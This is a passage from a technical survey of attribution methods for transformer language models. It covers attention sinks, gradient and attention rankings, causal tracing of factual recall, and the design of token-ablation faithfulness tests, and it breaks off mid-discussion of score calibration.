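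Their better evidence comes from training models of about 120 million parameters on contexts of different lengths, with the same total number of tokens. As they had predicted, sinks were almost absent with 128-token contexts and much more common with longer ones. The LLaMA 3.1 figures support their prediction that larger models have stronger sinks, but Gu and colleagues found this trend in only one of the five model families they examined. Over-mixing is compatible with the idea of unneeded attention, because a head that adds almost nothing also does little mixing.

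### Does the causal mask create sinks?

A third explanation is that the causal mask produces sinks. Wu and colleagues prove that influence collapses onto the first token in deep networks without a residual path, and they link sinks to this result. Chowdhury makes the stronger claim that the geometry of causal attention is the true origin of sinks.

Attention in untrained networks is nearly uniform, so position $i$ gives the first token a weight of about $1/i$. Averaged over the first 64 positions, this is about 0.07, far below Gu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 for a sink. In their training runs, sinks appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 steps. Yet early tokens in untrained networks already have high gradient norms. They can therefore have high influence without a sink, so a high gradient norm at the start of a prompt isn't evidence of one.

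The causal mask isn't enough to produce sinks later in training either, since the sigmoid models had the same mask but almost no sinks. Gu and colleagues also moved the sink by changing the training data. When they replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, 14% of the heads had a sink on the second token and only 2% on the first.

The mask probably still affects which position becomes the sink. The first position can attend only to itself, so no other token can change its hidden state, which may make it easy for heads to distinguish. When Gu and colleagues treated the first five tokens as a prefix and changed the mask accordingly, the sink fell on one of those five, but not always on the first.

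### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were debating whether attention explains predictions well before the term "attention sink" appeared. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then combined the hidden states with a single attention layer. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explained the predictions, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention weights should change the predictions.

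They computed Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, between the attention weights and a gradient score. The average was between 0.08 and 0.47 across the datasets. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the two measures put 70% of token pairs in the same order. Attention's correlation with the effect of leaving a word out was similarly weak, and gradients matched that effect better.

The score was the derivative with respect to the indicator that a word is present, which equals the absolute value of gradient × input. Jain and Wallace also held the attention weights fixed when differentiating, so the score included only the value pathway. This helps explain the average correlations of 0.48 to 0.84 that they found with a simpler network, which processed each word separately. In that network, each gradient score is the attention weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the word, so some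 agreement is guaranteed. In the recurrent network, every hidden state also contains information about the surrounding words, so the attention weight on a position no longer corresponds to a single word.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but they found other weights that highlighted "was" and produced essentially the same prediction. They argued that neither set of weights could therefore reliably show which words were responsible.

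Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to this second experiment. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, which doesn't show that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can offer *an* explanation without being the only possible one. They ran four tests of their own:

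- They fixed the attention weights to be equal for every word and trained the network again. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news task, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes. Changing the weights can't reveal much on a task that hardly needs attention.
- They trained the same network with eight random seeds. On film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank the attention weights stayed similar, but for patients without diabetes they already varied a lot from seed to seed.
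- They gave the recurrent network's attention weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its context. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.753, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.404 with equal weights.
- They trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention. These alternatives were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. When used in the simpler model, their weights did much worse than the original ones on three of the four tasks, but equally well on diagnosing anaemia.

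These experiments show that attention weights contain some information about which words are useful, even though they rank words differently from gradients and word removal. Jain and Wallace were right to warn against treating the highlighted words as the cause of a prediction. Neither paper's main experiments used a decoder-only transformer, where many heads in many layers attend to hidden states in which earlier heads have already mixed information from different tokens.

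### Adding value vectors and projections

A weighted length such as $a_j\|v_j\|$ measures how much a head copies from token $j$, but not whether the copied vector raises the target token's logit. The long value vector of token 2 could point in a direction that has no effect on the logit of "Paris", or in one that lowers it.

Ferrando and colleagues designed ALTI-Logit to account for both direction and mixing. It has four steps:

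1. At the final position, split each layer's attention output into one vector for each position that the heads read from. These vectors include the attention weights, $W_V$ and the output projection $W_O$, added up over all heads.
2. Multiply each vector by the target token's column of the unembedding matrix. This gives the number of logits that the position adds to or takes from the target in that layer.
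3. Estimate how much each input token has contributed to each hidden state. This is the job of ALTI, an earlier method, which gives every layer a matrix of shares whose rows sum to one and multiplies these matrices across layers. Attention rollout uses the same multiplication.
4. Distribute the logits from step 2 among the input tokens according to these shares, and add up the results over all layers.

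In an example from the paper, two hidden states add 10 and 4 logits to the target token "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first hidden state and a quarter of the second, so the method credits it with 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits. Without step 3, the method would credit all 14 logits to the tokens at those two positions.

ALTI-Logit's scores can be positive or negative, and subtracting the scores for "Rome" from those for "Paris" gives a contrastive version. The scores don't add up to the target's logit, because ALTI-Logit doesn't divide the outputs of the final position's MLP blocks among the input tokens. It also keeps the attention weights fixed at their observed values, so a token's score can differ from the effect of removing that token. In the three-token example, it would count only the small vector that token 1 contributes, not the large change in the other attention weights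 that removing token 1 would cause.

### When attention and gradients should agree

For a single head, adding the value and score pathways shows when the two measures match. Let $u$ be the gradient of the scalar output with respect to $o$, $q$ the query and $d_k$ the number of entries in a key. For a token before the position that is attending, and leaving out normalization, the gradient at its hidden state is

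$$a_j\left(W_V u + \frac{u \cdot (v_j - o)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\, W_K q\right)$$

The term $W_V u$ is the same for every token, so the gradient norm is proportional to the attention weight if the other term is negligible. That term is negligible when small changes barely affect the attention weights, or when all the value vectors have the same effect on the scalar output. If the head is also in the first layer, each of its input hidden states still belongs to a single token, so attention ranks the input tokens in the same order as the gradient through that head. Across many layers, attention rollout with well-chosen residual weights can approximate average gradient profiles, but the two may still disagree on a single prompt.

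The length of the value vector doesn't appear in the term for the value pathway, so a short value vector isn't enough to give a sink a small gradient. Normalization may make the gradient small, because it weakens the effect of small changes to a long hidden state, as it does for a long embedding. A sink can therefore have a large attention weight and a small gradient in the same layer. The gradient at its input embedding could still be large, because it also depends on earlier layers, where the hidden state was not yet long.

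We should also expect attention and gradients to disagree in later layers. Suppose an early head copies information about "Eiffel" to the position of "Tower", and a late head at "of" puts all its weight on "Tower". The late head's attention map shows only "Tower", while the gradient with respect to the input embeddings can also show the dependence on "Eiffel".

Averaging attention across heads can also mislead. If two heads both attend to "Eiffel", but one raises the logit of "Paris" and the other lowers it by a similar amount, their gradients can cancel while their average attention stays high. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reports that averaging attention weights across heads has proved an unreliable measure of influence. The paper's method instead uses ablation results to learn how much to count each head. It performs about as well as methods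 that ablate many tokens for each prediction, with much less computation.

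## When does a subject noun outrank the final token?

In the Eiffel Tower prompt, "of" has the favourable position and "Eiffel" determines the answer, so a gradient ranking could put either first. Two lines of research help show what to expect, but "subject" has a different meaning in each. In work on factual recall, the subject is the entity the fact is about, while in work on grammar it is the noun the verb agrees with. "The Eiffel Tower" is both in this prompt, but only the first in "We photographed the Eiffel Tower in the city of".

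### How a fact reaches the final position

Most of the evidence on factual recall comes from experiments in 2022 and 2023 on GPT2-XL and on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, the method behind the Eiffel Tower replication in the first section. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle":

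1. In the clean run, the experimenters record every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but copy one hidden state from the clean run back into its place. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

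The rise in probability from the second run to the third is the indirect effect of that hidden state. Across 1,000 facts in GPT2-XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Hidden states at the final position in the last layers also had strong effects. Meng and colleagues call this unsurprising because these states come just before the prediction.

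Restoring only the MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs there. When Meng and colleagues then froze the MLPs at that position in their corrupted state, restoring a hidden state in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, but restoring one higher up still did. Freezing attention made no similar difference. They concluded that the middle MLPs retrieve properties of the subject and that attention in higher layers copies these to the final position. These layer locations are only approximate, because experimenters usually restore a window of adjacent layers at once, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out.

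In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked information instead of restoring it. On about 1,200 prompts per model, all answered correctly, they stopped the final position from attending to chosen positions for nine layers of GPT2-XL or five of GPT-J. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens cut it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the final position would first collect information from words such as "city" about what kind of answer to give, and then information about the tower.

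To find out what the subject's hidden state contains, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, as if it came from the final layer, and took the 50 highest-scoring vocabulary tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". They then measured the share of these tokens, excluding common words, that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the subject's last token, this share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4.1% in GPT2-XL and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's input embeddings. Early MLPs added most of these attributes, and attention heads in the upper layers then extracted the answer in about 70% of predictions.

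Later work supports the importance of the subject's last token, but not always the separate roles assigned to MLPs and attention. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated causal tracing on GPT-J and found a similar pattern. It also found that the earliest attention layers have a strong effect at the subject's last token, which it attributes to the model assembling the pieces of the name. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention contributes more than the MLPs at this position in Qwen-based models. It also argues that the freezing test doesn't suppress attention's influence enough, so it blocks each module's output directly instead.

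This disagreement matters for ranking input tokens mainly when a name is split into several tokens. The hidden state at the last token of "Eiffel" may be decisive because attention has moved information there from the earlier tokens, which may be the ones that identify the tower. A high indirect effect at the last token therefore doesn't mean that its input embedding will have the highest gradient norm.

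### Why tracing doesn't settle the gradient ranking

Causal tracing can't compare the subject with the final token at the input. It adds noise only to the subject's embeddings, so the final token's embedding is the same in the clean and corrupted runs. Restoring that embedding changes nothing, so its indirect effect is zero by construction, however much the prediction depends on the token.

The gradient at an input embedding also combines many routes. Every route from token $i$ to the output passes through the hidden states of any chosen layer $l$, so by the chain rule

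$$g_i = \sum_{j=i}^{n} \left(\frac{\partial x_j^l}{\partial x_i}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j^l}$$

where $n$ is the final position. For the final token, the sum has one term. For "Eiffel", it has a term for every position from "Eiffel" to the end. These terms are vectors, so they can cancel. Suppose the route through the subject's own position contributes (3, 0) and a route through a later position contributes (−2, 0). The subject's gradient norm is then 1, and a final token with gradient (2, 0) outranks it, even though the largest single contribution comes from the subject.

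Heavy noise on the subject and blocked attention are also large interventions, closer to removal than to the tiny shift that a gradient describes. Meng and colleagues report that causal tracing was more informative than integrated gradients, but we can't infer from this whether "Eiffel" or "of" should rank first by gradient.

### Subject–verb agreement

Grammar provides a more direct test, because the methods score the input tokens themselves. In "A report about the Impressionists has", the verb is "has" because "report" is singular, even though the nearer noun, "Impressionists", is plural. Ferrando and colleagues, who designed ALTI-Logit, checked how high several methods ranked the noun that determines the verb. All the methods were contrastive, meaning they explained the difference between the right and wrong verb forms.

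The measure is the mean reciprocal rank: a sentence counts 1 if the right noun comes first, ½ if it comes second, ⅓ if it comes third, and so on. The results for GPT2-XL are:

| Test set | Average distance to the verb | Random order | Removing each token | Gradient norm | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases with a distracting noun | 3.9 | 0.510 | 0.576 | 0.686 | 0.945 |
| Longer sentences, set 1 | 8.0 | 0.352 | 0.416 | 0.467 | 0.638 |
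| Longer sentences, set 2 | 11.6 | 0.269 | 0.455 | 0.489 | 0.646 |
| Longer sentences, set 3 | 12.9 | 0.310 | 0.424 | 0.535 | 0.678 |
| Longer sentences, set 4 | 16.4 | 0.226 | 0.411 | 0.489 | 0.625 |

These averages limit how often the subject could have ranked first. Each sentence counts as 1 if the subject ranked first and at most ½ otherwise, so a mean of $m$ implies that the subject ranked first in a fraction of sentences between $2m - 1$ and $m$. ALTI-Logit therefore ranked it first in at least 89% of the short phrases, and the gradient norm did so in at least 37%. In the longer sentences, the gradient norm ranked it first in at most about half. When the subject didn't rank first, the scores don't show whether the final token or some other word outranked it.

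A ranking that agrees with grammar isn't necessarily faithful, but the subject seems to affect the model's prediction. In GPT2-XL, the relevant words did less to raise the correct form's score relative to the wrong form's when the model scored the wrong form higher. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the model is much more likely to fail when this contribution is small.

A different task in the same study gives the clearest case of an early noun outranking a final function word. In "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", the next word should be "Evelyn". In such prompts, that name appears about 15 tokens before the final "to" on average. Ranking tokens by gradient norm gave the name a mean reciprocal rank of 0.829, compared with 0.239 for a random order, so it ranked first, ahead of "to", in at least 65% of the prompts. However, "Evelyn" isn't the subject of the sentence,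 and the model only has to repeat it. The result suggests that a word can outrank the final token because it determines the answer, whatever its grammatical role.

Yin and Neubig scored the ordinary and contrastive gradient norms on the same sentences. For sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself", where the evidence is "Katherine", GPT-2's mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.478 with the ordinary norm to 0.809 with the contrastive one. Only the scalar output differed, so the prompt's wording and length can't explain the rise. But the random score was 0.718 because the prompts are very short, so the contrastive norm was only modestly better than chance.

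In sentences such as "This goose isn't bothering Edward", where the subject is next to the verb, the ordinary norm did better, scoring 0.917 compared with 0.843 for the contrastive norm. The prompt here is only "This goose", so the subject is also the final token, and a high score could be due to either role. In the "Katherine" sentence, the subject is at the start, where primacy bias could raise its score.

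(Yin and Neubig describe their GPT-2 as the version with 1.5 billion parameters. But their contrastive norm scores are closer to Ferrando and colleagues' results for GPT-2 Small than for GPT2-XL on all nine test sets that the two papers share, so they may have used the small model.)

A final function word sometimes ranks low even when it determines the answer. In "Phillip was lifting this", the word "this" requires "mouse" rather than "mice". On sentences of this kind, GPT2-XL's contrastive gradient norm gave the determiner a mean reciprocal rank of 0.264, compared with 0.453 for a random order. An earlier word therefore outranked the final token in at least about three quarters of the sentences. That word may often have been the subject, even though the subject doesn't determine the noun's number.

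### Strongly associated words

In *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, Oh and Schuler (2023) studied which kinds of context word contribute most to predictions in ordinary text, rather than in single constructions. They used an OPT language model with about 125 million parameters.

The method keeps a separate vector for each input token at every position and layer. Attention and normalization are linear when the attention weights and normalization factors are fixed at their actual values, so they can be applied to each vector separately. In the MLPs, the method replaces the activation function with its tangent at the actual input. The logits then equal the sum of one contribution per token, plus a remainder from the model's bias terms. A token's score is how much the log-probability of the next word falls when the token's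 contribution is subtracted from the logits.

Each contribution equals gradient × input for a logit, with attention weights and normalization factors held fixed. As with ALTI-Logit, the score can therefore differ from the effect of removing the token.

Oh and Schuler found that their scores correlated only weakly with gradient norms, and even more weakly with attention weights. They attribute part of the weak correlation with gradient norms to the norms shrinking towards zero when the model is confident, but this shrinkage doesn't affect how tokens rank within a prompt. Because they pooled tokens from many predictions, we can't tell from the correlation how often the two methods would give different top tokens.

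They then took the highest-scoring context word for each of 162,882 predicted words and tested what explained the size of its score. Association between the two words, as with "wedding" before "groom", explained the most, whether measured by how often they occur next to each other or in the same document. A direct grammatical link explained the second most, and reference to the same person or thing added very little.

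In a separate test, the high-scoring context words matched the right partner in verb-subject pairs 61% of the time, compared with 40% for words chosen at random from the same sentence. The figures were 70% and 22% for verbs and their direct objects, and 83% and 36% for adjectives and their nouns. So being a subject doesn't seem to give a word a special advantage.

"Eiffel" may also score high because "Eiffel" and "Paris" probably occur together very often. If so, "Eiffel" might score high even in a sentence about something else. Many facts that models recall correctly may involve such strong associations, which would make subjects look more influential than they generally are.

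Oh and Schuler also found that the highest-scoring word tended to have a larger score when it was further from the predicted word. But their regression included only the top word for each prediction, and a distant word may rank first only when its contribution is unusually large, so the result doesn't show that distance increases influence.

### The barking animal

*Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings*, a LessWrong post, uses a prompt in which a single word determines the answer. The prompt is "The animal that says bark is a", followed by a blank, and replacing "bark" with "neigh" should change the answer from "dog" to "horse". The post takes the gradient of the cross-entropy between the model's predictions for the two prompts, which shows how to shift each embedding to move the "bark" prediction toward the "neigh" prediction.

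The post says the three tokens with the largest L2 norms were "says", "dog" and "animal", in that order. But "dog" isn't in the prompt. It may be a mistake for "bark", or the label of the blank that the model fills in. If it stands for "bark", the word that determines the answer ranked second, behind a verb that is the same in both prompts. The grammatical subject, "animal", ranked third.

The model was ModernBERT-large, which has no causal mask, so every position can attend to every other. "Says" can draw on "bark" to its right, and the blank isn't the only position that can attend to the whole input, as the final token is in a decoder-only model. A single example from this model therefore can't show how a decoder would rank these words.

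The post also used the gradients to move the embeddings step by step until the prediction matched the one for "neigh". After 500 steps, the embedding of "bark" had moved about 0.8, while the distance from "bark" to "neigh" was about 2.5. It had moved more towards "neigh" than towards any other token, but "bark" was still the nearest word. Small shifts across the prompt were enough to change the answer. Because the other embeddings also moved, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of "bark".

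### Four conditions that might favour the subject

We can use these results to judge four conditions under which the subject might outrank the final token:

- The scalar output compares the target with a suitable rival. This has the best support, because the "Katherine" sentences were the same for both norms. It should help most when the final token affects both candidates alike, as "of" probably does with "Paris" and "Rome". When the subject is also the final token, the contrastive output can lower its score.
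- The answer changes with the subject. Causal tracing and attention blocking support this for large changes to the subject, and the "Evelyn" prompts support it for the gradient norm, although "Evelyn" isn't a subject. It isn't sufficient, because the gradient can be small when the model's response has levelled off or another word gives the same information. A useful comparison is a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is taller than I", where another building would leave the next word much the same.
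- The final token is a function word. This is a conjecture. The determiner results show that such a word can rank low, but Rahimi and colleagues found that function words have more of their influence at recent positions, which would favour "of" when the scalar output isn't contrastive.
- The prompt is short. This is also a conjecture, and the agreement results give it little support. The gradient norm did best on the short phrases. But among the longer sentences, its score stayed between 0.467 and 0.535 as the average distance doubled from 8 to 16.4, even though the random score fell from 0.352 to 0.226.

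### Separating role from position

To find out whether "Eiffel" scores high because of what it contributes or because of where it stands, a researcher can move it while keeping the fact the same:

- Early: "The Eiffel Tower, as the guide told us yesterday, is in the city of"
- Late: "As the guide told us yesterday, the Eiffel Tower is in the city of"

Both prompts have the same words and the same ending, and their lengths differ only by one comma. For both, the scalar output should be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

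Suppose the average share of the total gradient norm in comparison prompts is 4% at the early position, 2% at the late one and 8% for the final token. Three hypotheses then predict different shares for "Eiffel":

| Hypothesis | "Eiffel" early | "Eiffel" late |
|---|---|---|
| Only position matters | 4% | 2% |
| Only role matters | 12% | 12% |
| Role triples the usual score at each position | 12% | 6% |

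In the third case, "Eiffel" outranks "of" when it comes early but not when it comes late, although its role hasn't changed. Ranks alone would be misleading here, because its score is 3 times the average for its position in both positions. This shows that both role and position affect the score.

The filler between the subject and the end should also vary in length, for example from 0 to 200 tokens. If only role matters, the subject's score should hardly change as long as the model still gives the right answer. If only position matters, the score should follow the influence profile, and an unrelated noun in the same place should score about as high. Using several fillers would make the result less likely to depend on the words in one of them.

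A third version, "My friend who loves the Eiffel Tower lives in the city of", would separate the effect of being the subject from the effect of association with Paris. The fact is about the friend, but "Eiffel" may still make "Paris" more likely than "Rome". If "Eiffel" scores as high as in the original prompt, relative to the usual score at its position, then association explains the score better than its role as the subject of the fact.

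Some existing experiments cover parts of this design. Geva and colleagues varied the order of the subject and the other words, and information from the other words still reached the final position before information from the subject, so word order alone doesn't determine the order of these stages. But the experiment blocked attention between hidden states and didn't rank input embeddings. The agreement tests rank input tokens at different distances, but they use different sentences for each distance, so length and wording change together. Rahimi and colleagues used sliding windows to put the same words at every position, but they grouped the words by part of speech, which doesn't distinguish a noun that determines the answer from one that doesn't.

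## How should a gradient ranking be tested by ablation?

Human agreement with a gradient ranking that puts "Eiffel" first doesn't show that the model relied on the word. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) used sentence pairs in which people had marked the words that justify the correct label. In three models, the overlap between these words and the top-ranked tokens was almost uncorrelated (below 0.04 in absolute value) with how well the top-ranked tokens preserved the model's prediction.

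Ablation tests reliance more directly, but the result depends partly on how the researcher removes the token, because every method changes something besides the token's content.

### Six ways to remove a token

| Ablation | What it leaves intact | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The remaining tokens are all real | Later tokens move one position earlier, and the grammar often fails |
| Zero embedding | Length, positions and causal mask | The grammar, and the model never saw a zero vector in training |
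| Padding token | Length, positions and causal mask | The grammar, and the model rarely or never saw this token inside a text |
| Mean embedding | Length, positions and whatever most embeddings have in common | The grammar, and the average isn't the embedding of any token |
| Blocked attention | Every input embedding and position | The other attention weights grow to fill the gap |
| Plausible substitute | Grammar and familiar input, and positions if the token count is the same | It adds information that the original prompt didn't contain |

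Setting a token's embedding to zero doesn't remove the token from attention. In a model such as LLaMA, which has no bias terms, a zero embedding gives a zero key in the first layer, so the token's attention score is 0. The softmax still gives it a positive weight, because $e^0 = 1$. If the original score was −1, zeroing the embedding raises the token's weight. The token's query is also zero, so its position attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, and the second layer receives a mixture of them there.

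Qwen's padding token may be a poor filler because it is also the model's end-of-text marker. Liu and colleagues avoided using beginning- or end-of-text markers as fillers because these can act as attention sinks. *DMDIntel* (2026) instead replaces tokens with whitespace characters, which are at least common in ordinary text.

Blocking all attention to a token is the closest alternative to deleting it that leaves the other tokens' positions unchanged. If no later position can attend to the token in any layer, its embedding can't affect the prediction. The factual-recall experiments in the previous section blocked only some of this attention, so information from the token could still reach the final position through other positions.

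Replacing "Eiffel Tower" with a substitute such as "Colosseum" gives the model a normal sentence, but the test then measures a difference between two subjects. The log-probability of "Paris" falls both because the evidence for Paris is gone and because there is now evidence for Rome. Using several substitutes, including some with no strong link to any city, helps to separate these effects.

Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the choice between deleting and replacing tokens matters. They kept the 20% of tokens that a method ranked highest and either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other texts in the dataset. They then counted how often the kept tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model judging whether one sentence follows from another, the tokens ranked highest by attention did better than the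 random sets 86.4% of the time under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. The figures for gradients were 83.7% and 83.4%. Attention therefore looks slightly better than gradients under deletion and far worse under replacement.

Neither kind of ablation is always stricter. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate for attention rose from 71.3% under deletion to 91.8% under replacement. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves badly damaged text, while replacement preserves the review's length. In five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, switching the kind of ablation moved attention's win rate across 55%, their threshold for positive evidence.

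Filler tokens gave far lower win rates than deletion in their tests. With GPT-2 on short film reviews, the win rate for attention fell from 59.8% under deletion to 13.4% with padding tokens and 12.9% with "unknown" tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer has no separate token for either purpose, so both runs may have used its end-of-text marker, which would explain why the two filler results are so similar. These tests also replaced four-fifths of the text, a much larger disturbance than replacing a single token with padding.

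### The first and final tokens

The final token's content may help determine the answer, and its position is where the model produces the prediction. Deleting "of" from the Eiffel Tower prompt makes "city" the final token, so "Paris" may lose probability only because a place name is no longer the expected next word.

Zeroing the embedding of "of" keeps the final position but disrupts its attention. In a LLaMA-like model, that position's query in the first layer becomes zero, so every head in the layer attends equally from there to all tokens, and the prediction is then computed from this average. Blocking attention to the final token wouldn't remove its influence, because the residual stream carries its embedding forward without attention.

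A better test is to replace the token with one that requires the same kind of answer. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" can be changed to "The Eiffel Tower is in the city called", which must also be completed with the name of a city. If "Paris" loses much of its probability when "of" is zeroed but little when "called" replaces it, the first result doesn't show that the model depends on the word "of" in particular.

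The first token may be an attention sink, in which case removing it forces many heads to redistribute most of their attention, even if the token contributed almost no content. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with a beginning-of-text token, and removing that token greatly increased the model's loss.

If the prompt has no such token, its first word usually becomes the sink. Deleting "The" makes the first piece of "Eiffel" the first token, so it will probably become the new sink. That would change its hidden state a great deal and might change the information it carries about the tower. A large effect from deleting "The" could therefore come from damage to the hidden state of "Eiffel".

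Zeroing the first token has a different effect. The first position can attend only to itself, so in a model without bias terms, a zero embedding there keeps the hidden state at zero in every layer. The token's key is then always zero, so it can no longer act as a normal attention sink. Replacing "The" with another ordinary word avoids this, because sinks form on the first token almost regardless of what it is.

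If the model normally uses a beginning-of-text token, the researcher should keep it in the prompt but leave it out of the ranking. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) excludes special tokens when it ablates single tokens in factual prompts. If the model doesn't normally use a beginning-of-text token, the researcher can put the same short neutral text before every prompt, so that no word under study comes first.

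Fixing the attention weights can also separate a token's content from its effect on attention. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes two versions of the same test. In dynamic routing, the model recalculates its attention weights after the ablation. In fixed routing, it reuses the weights from the original prompt, so the output changes mainly because the content at the ablated positions has changed. If ablating the first token has a large effect with dynamic routing and a small one with fixed routing, the token mattered mostly as a position that receives attention. However, fixed routing combines hidden states and attention weights that wouldn't occur together in an ordinary run.

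### Measuring the change

Researchers commonly use three measures for a single ablation:

- The drop in log-probability is $\log p_y - \log p'_y$, where $p_y$ is the target token's probability before the ablation and $p'_y$ is its probability afterwards. A drop of 0.69 means that the probability has halved.
- The change in logit difference is the fall in $z_y - z_r$, where $r$ is a chosen rival such as "Rome". It leaves out anything that affects both candidates equally.
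- The KL divergence is $\sum_v p_v \log(p_v / p'_v)$. It covers the whole vocabulary and needs no target, but doesn't show whether the token supported or opposed "Paris".

These measures can rank two tokens differently. Suppose the original prompt gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8, "Rome" 0.1 and all other tokens together 0.1. The following numbers are invented, and the KL divergence treats the other tokens as a single category:

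| Token removed | "Paris" | "Rome" | Others | Log-probability drop | Change in logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "of" | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 0 | 1.85 |
| "Eiffel" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 2.08 | 0.54 |

Removing "of" makes a place name unlikely but leaves "Paris" eight times as probable as "Rome". Removing "Eiffel" makes the two cities equally probable. So "of" ranks first by log-probability and KL divergence, while "Eiffel" ranks first by logit difference. For a fair test, the ablation test should measure the change in the same scalar whose gradient was taken. A contrastive gradient should be compared with the change in logit difference, and a log-probability gradient with the drop in log-probability.

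Other measures test a set of top-ranked tokens, $R$, all at once. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when $R$ is missing, and sufficiency compares the full prompt with $R$ alone:

$$\mathrm{comp} = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}_{-R}), \qquad \mathrm{suff} = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}_{R})$$

Here $f$ is usually the target's probability. A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency value near zero. Some papers reverse the sufficiency scale so that higher is better. Basu and Chakraborty, for example, report the share of the model's prediction that remains, measured from its prediction on an empty text. In their illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, "gorgeous seductive" 0.72, and an empty text 0.50. The two words therefore preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the prediction. When the other words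 are replaced instead of deleted, the score is 0.61 and only 39% remains.

AOPC combines the results for several sizes of $R$. Liu and colleagues ablate the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens, record the log-probability drop $D_k$ at each fraction $k$, and add up the area with the trapezoidal rule:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \sum_i \tfrac12 (k_{i+1} - k_i)(D_{k_i} + D_{k_{i+1}})$$

With these fractions, the drop at 10% gets half the weight, the drop at 20% a third and the drop at 5% a sixth. Two AOPC scores are comparable only if they use the same fractions and the same kind of ablation. The measure suits long prompts better than short ones, since 5% of a ten-token prompt is half a token.

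Testing only one fraction of kept tokens can be misleading, because the better method may depend on the fraction. With GPT-2 on German text, Basu and Chakraborty found that when they kept the top 10% of tokens, gradients beat random sets 54.5% of the time and attention 47.2%. When they kept half the tokens, attention beat random sets 66.6% of the time and gradients 42.0%. An average over fractions would not show this reversal, so it helps to plot the results against the fraction kept.

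### When a score rewards keeping more words

Some researchers prefer soft perturbation, which removes tokens at random with probabilities that depend on their scores. Zhixue Zhao and Nikolaos Aletras introduced two such measures in 2023, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness. If token $i$ has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, Soft-NS keeps its embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. Soft-NC sets the embedding to zero with probability $s_i$ and otherwise keeps it.

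Both use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let $H_0$ be the distance between the original prediction and the prediction from an all-zero prompt, $H_{\mathrm{keep}}$ the distance after the Soft-NS perturbation, and $H_{\mathrm{remove}}$ the distance after the Soft-NC one. Then

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ H_0 - H_{\mathrm{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\mathrm{remove}}}{H_0}$$

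Huang and Chan point out that the expected number of words kept in the Soft-NS test is the sum of the scores. A method that gives every word a high score therefore keeps more of the prompt and preserves the prediction better, even if it ranks the words badly. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, plain gradients kept about 21 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.087. Random scores kept about 80 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.132, higher than every real method except Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM, which kept 62.

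In Soft-NC, high scores remove more words, which could also raise the result. The evidence for this bias is weaker because random scores had an unremarkable Soft-NC of 0.005 in the same comparison.

Their fix is to raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

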